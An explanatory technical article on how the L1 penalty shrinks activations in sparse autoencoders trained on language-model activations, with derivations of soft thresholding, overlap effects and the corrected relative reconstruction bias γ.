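# Activation shrinkage in L1-trained sparse autoencoders, and how to correct it after training

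## Sparse autoencoders and the L1 penalty

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that takes a vector from inside a larger network and rebuilds it as a sum of a few terms. Each term is a direction from a long learned list, multiplied by a non-negative number. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, train sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of language models in the hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name. To keep the number of terms small, the standard training method of 2023 added an L1 penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the multiplying numbers. The penalty also makes these numbers systematically too small, an effect that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

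These vectors are model activations, which a language model computes for each token (a word or a piece of one) at each layer. Individual neurons are poor units for interpreting them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, and that the overlap between directions does little harm because few concepts are present at once. If that is right, a faithful list must contain more directions than the vector has entries, and nearly all the multipliers should be zero on any one input.

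Each entry on the list corresponds to a latent, one unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer, and the multiplier is that latent's activation. (Most papers call a latent a "feature", and often use the same word for the concept behind it.) Bricken and colleagues split the outputs of 512 neurons into as few as 512 and as many as 131,072 latents. One latent in their main run of 4,096 responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The share of Arabic text rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Setting the activation to zero made the language model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and the effect was larger where the activation had been larger. Anyone who uses the autoencoder therefore relies on the size of an activation as well as on whether it is above zero.

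### From input to reconstruction

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an input with $n$ coordinates and $M$ for the number of latents, usually several times $n$. The baseline form in Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which follows Bricken and colleagues, has two steps:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

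The first step is the encoder. It subtracts a learned centre $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from the input, takes the dot product of the result with each of $M$ encoder rows, and adds a bias for each latent. The ReLU then leaves positive scores alone and replaces negative ones with zero, which gives the activations $f_1, \dots, f_M$. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each activation by that latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), adds the products, and puts the centre back. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

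$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i .$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second term penalises large activations, and the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because activations are never negative, their sum equals their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used one matrix for both encoding and decoding, so each latent detects and writes along the same direction. Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices. They found that latents with similar decoder directions end up with encoder rows that tilt away from each other, which stops one latent from firing on the other's inputs.

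Papers also write the loss in different ways, so their coefficients are not directly comparable. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the $n$ coordinates but leave the penalty as a sum. Their coefficient $c$ corresponds to $\lambda = nc$ in the formula above, or $512c$ for vectors of 512 coordinates. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so $\lambda$ is twice its coefficient.

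The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the inputs, so $\lambda$ alone is a poor guide to how strong the penalty was. If every input doubles in length and the latents' activations double with it, the squared error grows fourfold and the penalty only twofold, so $\lambda$ has to double to keep the same balance. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) lists coefficients from 0.01 to 700 for autoencoders on six language models and cautions that they are not comparable across models for this reason.

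### Why a sum stands in for a count

Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, but gradient descent can't minimize this count directly because it has no usable gradient. If a latent's activation falls from 2 to 1.99, the count stays the same, so the derivative is zero. The count changes only when the activation reaches zero, where it jumps and therefore has no derivative.

There are more than $10^{53}$ ways to choose 20 active latents out of 4,096, so searching through them directly is infeasible. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

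Unlike a count of active latents, the L1 penalty has a slope that training can follow. Its derivative with respect to any active latent's activation is $\lambda$, whether the activation is 10 or 0.01. This constant slope produces exact zeros, because the loss is lower with a latent off if activating it reduces the reconstruction error by less than $\lambda$ per unit of activation. A penalty on the squares of the activations would weaken as they approached zero and would tend to leave many small nonzero activations. But the L1 penalty is a hundred times larger for an activation of 10 than for one of 0.1, although a count would treat them the same. Slightly lowering the larger activation can therefore reduce the loss even when the latent plainly belongs in the reconstruction.

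Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments and proofs that an L1 penalty can recover the directions that generated a dataset. The proofs hold only under certain conditions. Chaudhry and colleagues stress one of these, that inactive latents must not correlate too strongly with active ones, and argue that the large sets of overlapping directions learned from language models necessarily violate it. The practical case for L1 therefore rests mostly on the fact that people could interpret many of the latents it produced.

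With the decoder fixed, finding the best activations for one input under this loss is a classical statistics problem called the Lasso, which solvers approach by refining their answer over many iterations. A sparse autoencoder instead makes a single pass through one matrix and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose this weaker method because it scales to billions of inputs and because they worried that a stronger solver might find directions in the vectors that the language model itself cannot access. An activation can therefore be wrong both because the penalty pulls even the exact Lasso solution downwards and because the one-pass encoder only approximates that solution.

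### Why decoder directions have unit length

The loss as written has a loophole. Pick a latent, multiply its encoder row and its bias by some positive number $a$ below 1, and divide its decoder direction by $a$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the activation becomes $af_i$, and the vector which the latent adds to the reconstruction is

$$(a f_i)\left(\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{a}\right) = f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

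the same as before. The reconstruction has not moved and the same latents are active on the same inputs, yet this latent's share of the penalty has dropped by the factor $a$. With $a = 0.01$ it falls by 99%. Gradient descent could go on like this indefinitely, shrinking activations and growing the decoder, until the penalty no longer had any force.

In *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, Goroshin and LeCun (2013) described this problem as a "scale ambiguity" of L1 regularisation and solved it by fixing the length of the decoder directions at 1. In their experiments, they rescaled the directions after every ten gradient updates. Work on language models has kept this solution with small variations. For example, *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) divides each direction by its length as part of the decoder.

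When $\mathbf{d}_i$ has unit length, $f_i$ is also the length of the vector that latent $i$ contributes, in the same units as the language model's activations. If $f_i$ is 20% too low, that vector is 20% too short, because the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ is fixed and can't compensate.

### Measuring a trained autoencoder

L0, the average number of active latents per input, is the usual measure of sparsity. It is easy to compute after training but has no useful gradient to train on. Raising $\lambda$ generally lowers L0 and worsens the reconstruction, so a fair comparison of two training methods requires many autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each type at a range of coefficients and compared the resulting curves of reconstruction quality against L0.

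The simplest measure of reconstruction error is the mean squared error, the average of $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ over a set of inputs, which some papers also divide by $n$. Dividing instead by the variance of the inputs gives the fraction of variance unexplained. Both measures give the most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most, and in some models a single direction dominates. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

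A second group of measures tracks how much the language model's predictions worsen when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activation at one layer. The perplexity gap is the resulting increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 20 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a rescaled version called loss recovered, where a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an all-zero output scores 0%.

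Some latents are dead, meaning they stay at zero on every input in a large sample. The ReLU's slope is zero for negative scores, so a latent whose score is negative on every input receives no gradient and stays dead. Bricken and colleagues checked four times during training for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, and reset them to point at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Rescaling activations after training cannot repair dead latents, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

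### One output, two jobs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that each encoder output has two functions. Whether it is above zero determines if the latent takes part in the reconstruction (detection), and its value determines how strongly (estimation). Detection needs the penalty, because without it far too many latents would be active. In estimation, the penalty adds error without increasing sparsity. Once a latent is on, lowering its activation from 3 to 2.8 makes the reconstruction worse and does not change the number of active latents.

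Even without the L1 penalty, a ReLU encoder struggles to keep a latent at zero when its concept is absent and also give the correct activation when it is present. Goroshin and LeCun note that a ReLU with a bias acts as a one-sided shrink function, which subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero. Suppose a latent's encoder row gives a score of 0.6 on inputs that merely resemble its concept, and scores of 2 or 3, the correct activations, on inputs that contain it. A bias of −1 turns the 0.6 into zero, but it also reduces 2 and 3 to 1 and 2. Multiplying the row and the bias by 1.5 restores the 3 but turns the 2 into 1.5. No choice of slope and bias gets both activations right while keeping the 0.6 at zero.

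Work by Delisle and Tan complicates the claim that only detection needs the penalty. They studied TopK autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest activations on each input and normally use no L1 term. In models where one direction dominates the variance, a single well-aligned latent can reconstruct that direction, or several poorly aligned latents can do it together while their other components cancel. The squared error is the same either way, so each training run settles on a different group. Because decoder directions have unit length, using several poorly aligned latents requires a larger sum of activations, so adding an L1 term favors the single latent.

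On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added such a term and compared runs with different random seeds, looking at the 50 latents whose removal hurt the language model most. The share of these with a close match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 stayed almost unchanged at about 64. Plain L1 autoencoders scored between 95% and 100% on the same test in eight language models. A penalty on magnitudes can thus help determine which directions the decoder learns, as well as which latents are active. This is a reason to be careful about dropping the penalty from training, but a much weaker reason to keep the distorted magnitudes once the directions have been learned.

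### From the Lasso to 2026

Statisticians knew about L1 shrinkage long before anyone trained an autoencoder on a language model. In 1996 Robert Tibshirani introduced the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, and its name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". By 2013 Goroshin and LeCun described L1 as the usual penalty in sparse autoencoders. The method reached language models in autumn 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues applied it to the small open Pythia models and Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer transformer. In February 2024 Wright and Sharkey identified the low activations that the penalty causes and called them feature suppression. Training methods that avoid the problem soon followed: Gated autoencoders, TopK, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),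 a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents TopK as free of shrinkage because it does not suppress magnitudes.

Researchers still train sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues trained plain L1 autoencoders on Pythia-70M in 2026 as a comparison for their own method, and found magnitudes up to about 25% too low. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* trains new L1 autoencoders on models as recent as Gemma 4, and *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* trains one for each attention head it studies. Researchers also reuse older ones. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) takes its ReLU baseline for GPT-2 small from a set that Joseph Bloom published in 2024.

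## Calculating how much the penalty shrinks an activation

If the decoder is fixed and the encoder can output whatever activations minimise the loss on each input, we can use calculus to find how much the penalty shrinks each activation. A real encoder only approximates these activations, so the result is a prediction to check against measurements.

### One latent on its own

Take an input that, once the centre is subtracted, consists of a single decoder direction multiplied by a true strength $g$. The direction has unit length, so an activation of $a$ leaves a squared error of $(a-g)^2$, and the loss is

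$$\mathcal{L}(a) = (a-g)^2 + \lambda a, \qquad a \ge 0.$$

Its derivative is $2(a-g)+\lambda$, which equals zero at $a = g - \lambda/2$. If $g$ is below $\lambda/2$, that value would be negative. The loss then rises all the way from $a=0$ upwards, and the best activation is zero. Together,

$$a^* = \max\left(g - \frac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right).$$

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. It never returns $g$ itself because the squared error is almost flat near the correct value. Lowering the activation from $g$ to $g-0.1$ adds 0.01 to the squared error and removes $0.1\lambda$ from the penalty. Further reductions keep lowering the loss until the activation is $\lambda/2$ too small, where the squared error rises as fast as the penalty falls. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with $g=1$ and $\lambda=1$. A perfect reconstruction and an inactive latent both have a loss of 1, but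 an activation of 0.5 has a loss of 0.75.

The result also holds for multiple latents if their decoder directions are at right angles to each other, because the squared error then splits into a separate term for each direction. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove this case for the same loss in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*.

In the formula, $\lambda/2$ is both the strength a latent must exceed to be active and the amount subtracted from every active latent. If stray signals reach a strength of 0.5, keeping them out requires $\lambda$ to be at least 1, which makes every genuine activation at least 0.5 too low.

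The penalty removes the largest share of a signal when the signal is spread thinly over many directions. Ma and colleagues model an input as one stable component of strength $a$ plus a random component of typical length $b$, spread evenly over many other directions. Their activations can take either sign. With $\lambda=1$ and both $a$ and $b$ equal to 5, the stable component shrinks to 4.5 and keeps 81% of its squared length. If the random component covers 100 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.5, which equals the threshold, and their formula gives an expected 15% of its squared length remaining. If it covers 400 directions with the same total length, only about 1% remains.

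### The size of the subtraction in practice

The amount subtracted depends on how a paper writes its loss. In the notation of Chaudhry and colleagues, it is the whole coefficient instead of half. With a coefficient $c$ and a squared error averaged over the input's $d$ coordinates (the $n$ of the earlier formulas), $\lambda$ equals $cd$, so the rule becomes

$$a^* = \max\left(g - \frac{cd}{2},\ 0\right).$$

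A coefficient of $c = 0.002$ looks tiny. For vectors of 512 coordinates, though, it subtracts $0.002 \times 512 / 2 = 0.512$ from every activation:

| True strength | Activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 51.2% |
| 5 | 4.488 | 10.2% |
| 20 | 19.488 | 2.6% |

The penalty lowers every surviving activation by the same amount, so weak activations lose a far larger share of their strength, and the weakest become zero. No single gain can correct a latent whose strength varies, because a true strength of 1 needs multiplying by 2.05 and a true strength of 5 by only 1.11.

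These figures hold only if the code computes the loss exactly as written. If the code also averaged the penalty over 2,048 latents, for example, it would subtract 0.00025 instead of 0.512. Applying the formula to a published autoencoder therefore requires checking the training code as well as the coefficient.

Measured shrinkage falls in the middle of the table's range. Chaudhry and colleagues reported shrinkage of up to 25% for Pythia-70M, in autoencoders with about 22 active latents per input. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), re-optimising the active latents without the penalty raised their activations by nearly a quarter on average, which corresponds to shrinkage of nearly a fifth.

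The constant subtraction is peculiar to L1. Chaudhry and colleagues propose an autoencoder with a weighted L1 penalty and a second penalty on the squares of the activations. For a single latent with weight $w$, their loss gives

$$a^* = \frac{g - \lambda_1 w}{1 + 2\lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the coefficients of the two penalties. The squared penalty shrinks all activations by the same percentage. At the value they use on Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, that percentage is 0.02, so nearly all the remaining shrinkage comes from the numerator. Their method lowers it by giving latents with high average activations a small $w$, down to a floor of 0.01.

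### Several latents at once

Decoder directions learned from language models are rarely at right angles, and overlap changes the amount subtracted. Put the active decoder directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$, and let $G = D^\top D$ hold their inner products. Because the directions have unit length, $G$ has ones on its diagonal and cosines everywhere else. With $\mathbf{x}$ now standing for the input after centring and $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones, the loss on this active set is $\|\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{a}$. Setting its gradient to zero gives

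$$G\mathbf{a} = D^\top\mathbf{x} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\mathbf{1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbf{a}^* = \underbrace{G^{-1}D^\top\mathbf{x}}_{\text{least squares}} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,G^{-1}\mathbf{1}.$$

The first term contains the activations that would minimise the squared error alone with the same latents active. If the input is a sum of these latents' directions, these activations are the true strengths. The second term is the shrinkage, which is present even if the active set is exactly right, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also points out.

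The formula needs $G$ to be invertible, which fails if one active direction is a linear combination of the others. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that, in general, there is either one solution or infinitely many, and that all solutions share the same reconstruction and the same sum of absolute activations. So when directions are redundant, the loss can determine this sum without determining how it is divided among the latents.

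For two latents whose directions have cosine $\rho$, both entries of $G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ equal $1/(1+\rho)$, and each activation drops by

$$\frac{\lambda/2}{1+\rho}.$$

With a cosine of 0.5 and $\lambda=1$, the drop is $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$. True strengths of 2 and 1 come out at 1.67 and 0.67, which is better than the 1.5 and 0.5 they would have if the directions were at right angles. A negative cosine has the opposite effect:

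| Cosine | Subtracted from each | Strength 2 becomes | Strength 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Two directions with a negative cosine partly cancel, so a reconstruction of a given length needs more activation and incurs a larger penalty. Shrinking both activations therefore lowers the penalty more for the same loss of accuracy. At a cosine of −0.5, the weaker latent's activation reaches zero. At lower cosines, the formula would make it negative, which a ReLU can't output, so the solution has to be recalculated with only the stronger latent active. At −0.8, the stronger latent's activation is 0.7, about a third of its true strength.

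When many latents are active, small overlaps between their directions can make the one-latent figure too high or too low by a factor of two or three. If $k$ latents all have the same cosine $\rho$ with one another, each activation shrinks by $(\lambda/2)/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. For 50 latents with a cosine of 0.05, the denominator is 3.45, so the shrinkage of 0.512 in the earlier example falls to 0.15. With a cosine of −0.01, the shrinkage rises to 1.0.

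The penalty can shrink latents by different amounts and even raise some activations. Suppose latents B and C are at right angles, and latent A points between them, with a cosine of 0.6 to each. For $\lambda=1$, the formula lowers B and C by 0.71 each and raises A by 0.36. If all three have a true strength of 2, B and C become 1.29 and A becomes 2.36. One unit of A replaces parts of both B and C, so moving activation onto A lowers the total penalty. The sum of the activations always falls, because $\mathbf{1}^\top G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ is positive for any invertible $G$, but whether a single activation rises or falls depends on the latent's neighbours.

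The same calculation shows that the penalty can activate a latent whose true strength is zero. If A's true strength is zero and B's and C's are still 2, the solution gives A an activation of 0.36. Shrinking B and C leaves an error in the reconstruction, and activating A reduces that error. When the active latents are at right angles to each other, this happens whenever an inactive latent's cosines with them add up to more than 1. With 50 active latents, an average cosine just above 0.02 is enough. The condition doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so on noise-free inputs a weaker penalty reduces the false activation but doesn't remove it.

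This is a concrete case of Chaudhry and colleagues' argument that large dictionaries violate the conditions under which the Lasso selects the correct active set. They add that plain L1 autoencoders need large penalties to suppress correlated latents, and they attribute the severe shrinkage on Pythia-70M to those penalties. A positive overlap can therefore reduce shrinkage at a given $\lambda$ but also lead researchers to choose a larger $\lambda$.

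### Why frequency drops out

Rare latents might seem to suffer more, since they contribute less to the average reconstruction error. In the one-latent model they don't. If a concept is present with strength $g$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs and the latent is off otherwise, the average loss is

$$p\left[(a-g)^2 + \lambda a\right] + (1-p)\cdot 0 .$$

The fraction $p$ multiplies both the error and the penalty, so the best activation is $g-\lambda/2$ whether the concept appears in half of all inputs or one in a million. The same result holds when the concept's strength varies from input to input. If the directions are at right angles, the encoder can take the dot product of the input with the decoder direction, use a bias of $-\lambda/2$, and produce the soft-thresholded value for every input.

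Frequency cancels out only when the penalty is uniform. Chaudhry and colleagues instead weight each latent's penalty by the inverse of its average activation, raised to the power 0.5. The average covers all inputs, including those where the latent is zero, so the weight depends on how often the latent is active. If one latent is active a hundred times less often than another but is equally strong when active, its weight is ten times larger, and so is the amount subtracted from its activation, unless the weight reaches its upper limit.

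The cancellation also assumes that other latents don't interfere. But in Pythia-70M autoencoders, the corrections learned in fine-tuning are larger for frequently active latents, so the one-latent model is incomplete.

### Noise lowers activations without any penalty

Some underestimation would remain if $\lambda$ were zero. An encoder row responds partly to other concepts whose directions overlap with its own, so its score is a noisy measurement of the true strength. Write the score as $s = g + e$, where the noise $e$ averages zero, has variance $\sigma^2$, and is independent of $g$. The multiplier that minimises the squared error between $\beta s$ and $g$ is

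$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2] + \sigma^2},$$

which is below 1 whenever there is noise. Statisticians call this regression dilution, and the L1 coefficient appears nowhere in it. A larger multiplier would get the average strength right but would amplify the noise by more than it gained.

The multiplier is smaller for rarer concepts. If a concept has strength 1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs and is absent from the rest, then $\mathbb{E}[g^2]=p$. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the multiplier is 0.98 if the concept is present on half of inputs and 0.5 if it is present on 1%. In the rare case, the best linear estimate halves the real activations because doing so reduces the error from noise on the 99% of inputs where the concept is absent.

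Dilution removes a percentage of an activation, whereas the penalty removes a constant amount. Refitting the multiplier without the penalty gives 0.5 again, because 0.5 already minimized the squared error. A refit can therefore remove the penalty's effect and still leave activations below their true strengths. Dilution also doesn't explain the frequency pattern in Pythia-70M, because it mainly affects rare latents and refitting a multiplier doesn't correct it.

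The linear example overstates the problem for real autoencoders, because a ReLU with a threshold can block most of the noise on inputs where the concept is absent. But a ReLU that zeroes weak scores also lowers strong ones, as in the earlier example with a bias of −1. In a toy case from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts false activations from half of the inputs without the concept to about 16%. It also turns a typical score of 2 into 1.

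### How the scale of the inputs sets the strength of the penalty

The formula subtracts a fixed length, so its relative effect depends on how long the inputs are. If every model activation were ten times larger, a latent with a true strength of 1 would have a true strength of 10, and subtracting 0.512 would shrink it by 5% instead of 51%. Autoencoders trained on two layers with the same coefficient can therefore differ greatly in shrinkage because one layer has longer vectors.

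For their Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B baselines, Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the squared error by the average length of the inputs as well as by the number of coordinates, so that hyperparameters would transfer better. If $m$ is that average length, the penalty subtracts $cdm/2$ from an activation. This amount grows in proportion to the scale of the inputs, so rescaling them doesn't change the percentage lost.

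Chaudhry and colleagues instead rescale each token's vector to length 1, so every true strength is relative to the length of its own input. If 22 active latents were equally strong and at right angles, each would have a strength of about 0.21, and subtracting only 0.05 would shrink each by about 25%. A coefficient that would have a negligible effect on unscaled inputs can therefore cause severe shrinkage on normalised ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends recording input centring, input normalisation and decoder norms whenever comparing autoencoders, and the formula requires all three.

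The formula implies that, for a fixed $\lambda$, inputs with large norms don't necessarily suffer more shrinkage. A longer reconstruction needs larger activations and so incurs a larger penalty, but how far an activation falls depends only on the penalty's slope, which doesn't increase with its size. The same is true in a simplified version that replaces the sum of activations with the length $r$ of the reconstruction. For an input of length $R$ and a reconstruction pointing the same way, the loss is $(R-r)^2 + \lambda r$. This is smallest at $r = R - \lambda/2$, so the ratio $r/R$ moves closer to 1 as the input gets longer.

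When several latents are active, the effect of shrinkage depends on whether an input is long because its latents are strong or because many are active. Suppose 25 latents are active at right angles, each with a true strength of 2, which gives an input of length 10. Subtracting 0.512 from each leaves a reconstruction 74% as long as the input. Doubling the strengths doubles the input's length and raises this ratio to 87%. If the input's length doubles because 100 latents are active instead of 25, the ratio stays at 74%, though the missing length doubles from 2.6 to 5.1. High-norm inputs can therefore lose more length in absolute terms, but they lose a larger share only if their latents are also weaker or $\lambda$ is larger.

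Longer inputs do activate some weak latents. In the example above, a latent with a true strength of 0.4 is off. If its strength doubles to 0.8, it switches on, but its activation is 0.288, which is 64% too low. Scaling up the inputs at a fixed $\lambda$ therefore activates more latents and reduces the percentage lost by those that were already active.

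## Measuring shrinkage from the size of reconstructions

Predicting shrinkage from the formula requires the true strengths of the concepts in an input, which nobody can observe in a language model, but the length of a reconstruction is easy to measure. An autoencoder with heavy shrinkage should return vectors shorter than its inputs. The L2 ratio checks for this by dividing the length of each reconstruction by the length of its input and averaging the result over many inputs.

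### The L2 ratio on Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey measured the ratio on six autoencoders they had trained on Pythia-70m, one for the residual stream at each layer. The residual stream is the vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. In Pythia-70m it has 512 coordinates, and each autoencoder has 2,048 latents. They used an L1 coefficient of 0.002, with the squared error averaged over coordinates, and made six passes through 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

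| Layer | L2 ratio | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 13.3 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 16.8 | 112 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 45.5 | 422 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 38.5 | 248 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 49.8 | 72 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 80.7 | 6 |

Five of the six autoencoders return vectors that are 11% to 16% too short on average. By the earlier formula, the penalty should subtract 0.512 from each activation. If an input consisted entirely of equally strong latents at right angles to each other, the shortfall would imply a true strength of about 4.5 per latent at layer 1 and 3.3 at layer 3.

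At layer 6 the same calculation gives a true strength above 100. Either the vectors at this last layer are far longer than those at other layers, or something other than accurate activations is keeping the ratio high. A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee a small error, since the layer 6 autoencoder had the largest mean squared error of the six, 0.117 compared with 0.016 at layer 1.

### Short reconstructions without shrinkage

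Suppose the input is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the autoencoder has a latent for the first coordinate but none for the second. The best it can output is (4, 0), which gives an L2 ratio of 0.8 even though the activation is correct. If the penalty then lowers the activation to 3, the output becomes (3, 0) and the ratio falls to 0.6, but only the drop from 0.8 is due to shrinkage.

An autoencoder with latents for both coordinates could also produce a ratio of 0.8 by outputting (3.2, 2.4), where both activations are 20% too low. We can't tell this case from (4, 0) using the ratio alone.

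Real autoencoders always miss part of the input, because some concepts have no latent and others are too weak to activate their latents. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the peer-reviewed version of their paper, that an imperfect autoencoder must return vectors with a smaller mean squared length than its inputs even without shrinkage. If it misses a quarter of the squared length and gets everything else right, the ratio of output length to input length is $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.866$, almost exactly what Wright and Sharkey measured at layers 2 and 5.

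Their ratios alone therefore don't prove that the penalty shrank the activations. Layer 3 has the lowest ratio and the most dead latents, as one would expect if missing concepts lowered the ratios, but layer 5 has the same ratio as layer 2 with fewer dead latents. Fine-tuning without the penalty raised the ratios at layers 1 to 5 but left them below 1, so the penalty and missing concepts probably both contributed.

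### A measure that ignores the missing part

The relative reconstruction bias, γ, is the number by which reconstructions should be divided to minimise the squared error. To derive it, multiply every reconstruction by a common factor $m$ and expand the mean squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|m\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|_2^2 = m^2A - 2mB + C,$$

where $A=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ is the mean squared length of the reconstructions, $B=\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]$ is their mean inner product with the inputs, and $C=\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2$ is the mean squared length of the inputs. The derivative, $2mA-2B$, is zero at $m=B/A$. Since γ is a divisor,

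$$\gamma = \frac{1}{m} = \frac{A}{B} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]}.$$

For the input (4, 3), this gives:

| Output | L2 ratio | $A$ | $B$ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 0.6 | 9 | 12 | 0.75 |
| (3.2, 2.4) | 0.8 | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |
| (3, 4) | 1.0 | 25 | 24 | 1.04 |

The missing coordinate adds nothing to $A$ or $B$ because the output there is zero. In the last row, the output has the right length but points in the wrong direction. Shortening it slightly would bring it closer to the input, so γ is above 1.

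Training code rarely logs the inner product $B$, but it usually logs the mean squared error, $R = A - 2B + C$. Solving this for $B$ and substituting gives

$$\gamma = \frac{2A}{A + C - R}.$$

For the output (3, 0), the error is 10 and γ is $18/(9+25-10) = 0.75$, as before.

The same formula shows how little an L2 ratio reveals without the reconstruction error. If all inputs have the same length and all reconstructions have 0.868 times that length, γ depends on the squared error as follows:

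| Squared error, as a share of the input's squared length | γ |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (the minimum possible) | 0.868 |
| 10% | 0.911 |
| 20% | 0.970 |
| 25% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.04 |

### The correction to the published formula

The first published version of the Gated SAE paper gave a different formula:

$$\gamma_{\text{old}} = \sqrt{\frac{A}{C-R}}.$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Sam Marks with finding the error. He checked the formula on a one-dimensional input of 1 with a reconstruction of 0.5. The reconstruction is half as long as the input, so γ should be 0.5, but the formula gives $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577.

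The derivation used the original error $R$ inside the square root, but it should have used $R^*$, the error that remains after rescaling all the reconstructions by the best common factor. This remaining error is orthogonal to the reconstructions on average, so $A/\gamma^2 = C - R^*$.

Marks also found that the definition mistakenly rescaled the input to fit the reconstruction. The corrected definition rescales the reconstruction to fit the input instead. The two scaling factors are not reciprocals. If the input is (4, 3) and the reconstruction is (4, 0), the original definition gives a factor of $16/25 = 0.64$, which counts the missing coordinate as shrinkage.

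The paper's conclusion survived because the two formulas always agree on whether there is shrinkage. Substituting one into the other gives

$$\gamma_{\text{old}} = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}}.$$

This equals 1 when γ equals 1, is below 1 when γ is below 1, and ranks autoencoders in the same order as γ. It understates shrinkage, but only slightly when γ is close to 1. A γ of 0.9 comes out as 0.905, and a γ of 0.8 as 0.816. The team redrew their plot with the corrected formula and found the same pattern.

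### Why a converged L1 autoencoder has γ below 1

Training itself puts a limit on γ. Multiplying every encoder row and encoder bias by $m$ multiplies every activation by $m$. If $S$ is the mean sum of activations and both vectors start from the centre, the average loss becomes

$$m^2A - 2mB + C + \lambda m S.$$

If training has converged, no rescaling can lower the loss, so the derivative must be zero at $m=1$. This gives $B = A + \lambda S/2$, and therefore

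$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{S}{A}.$$

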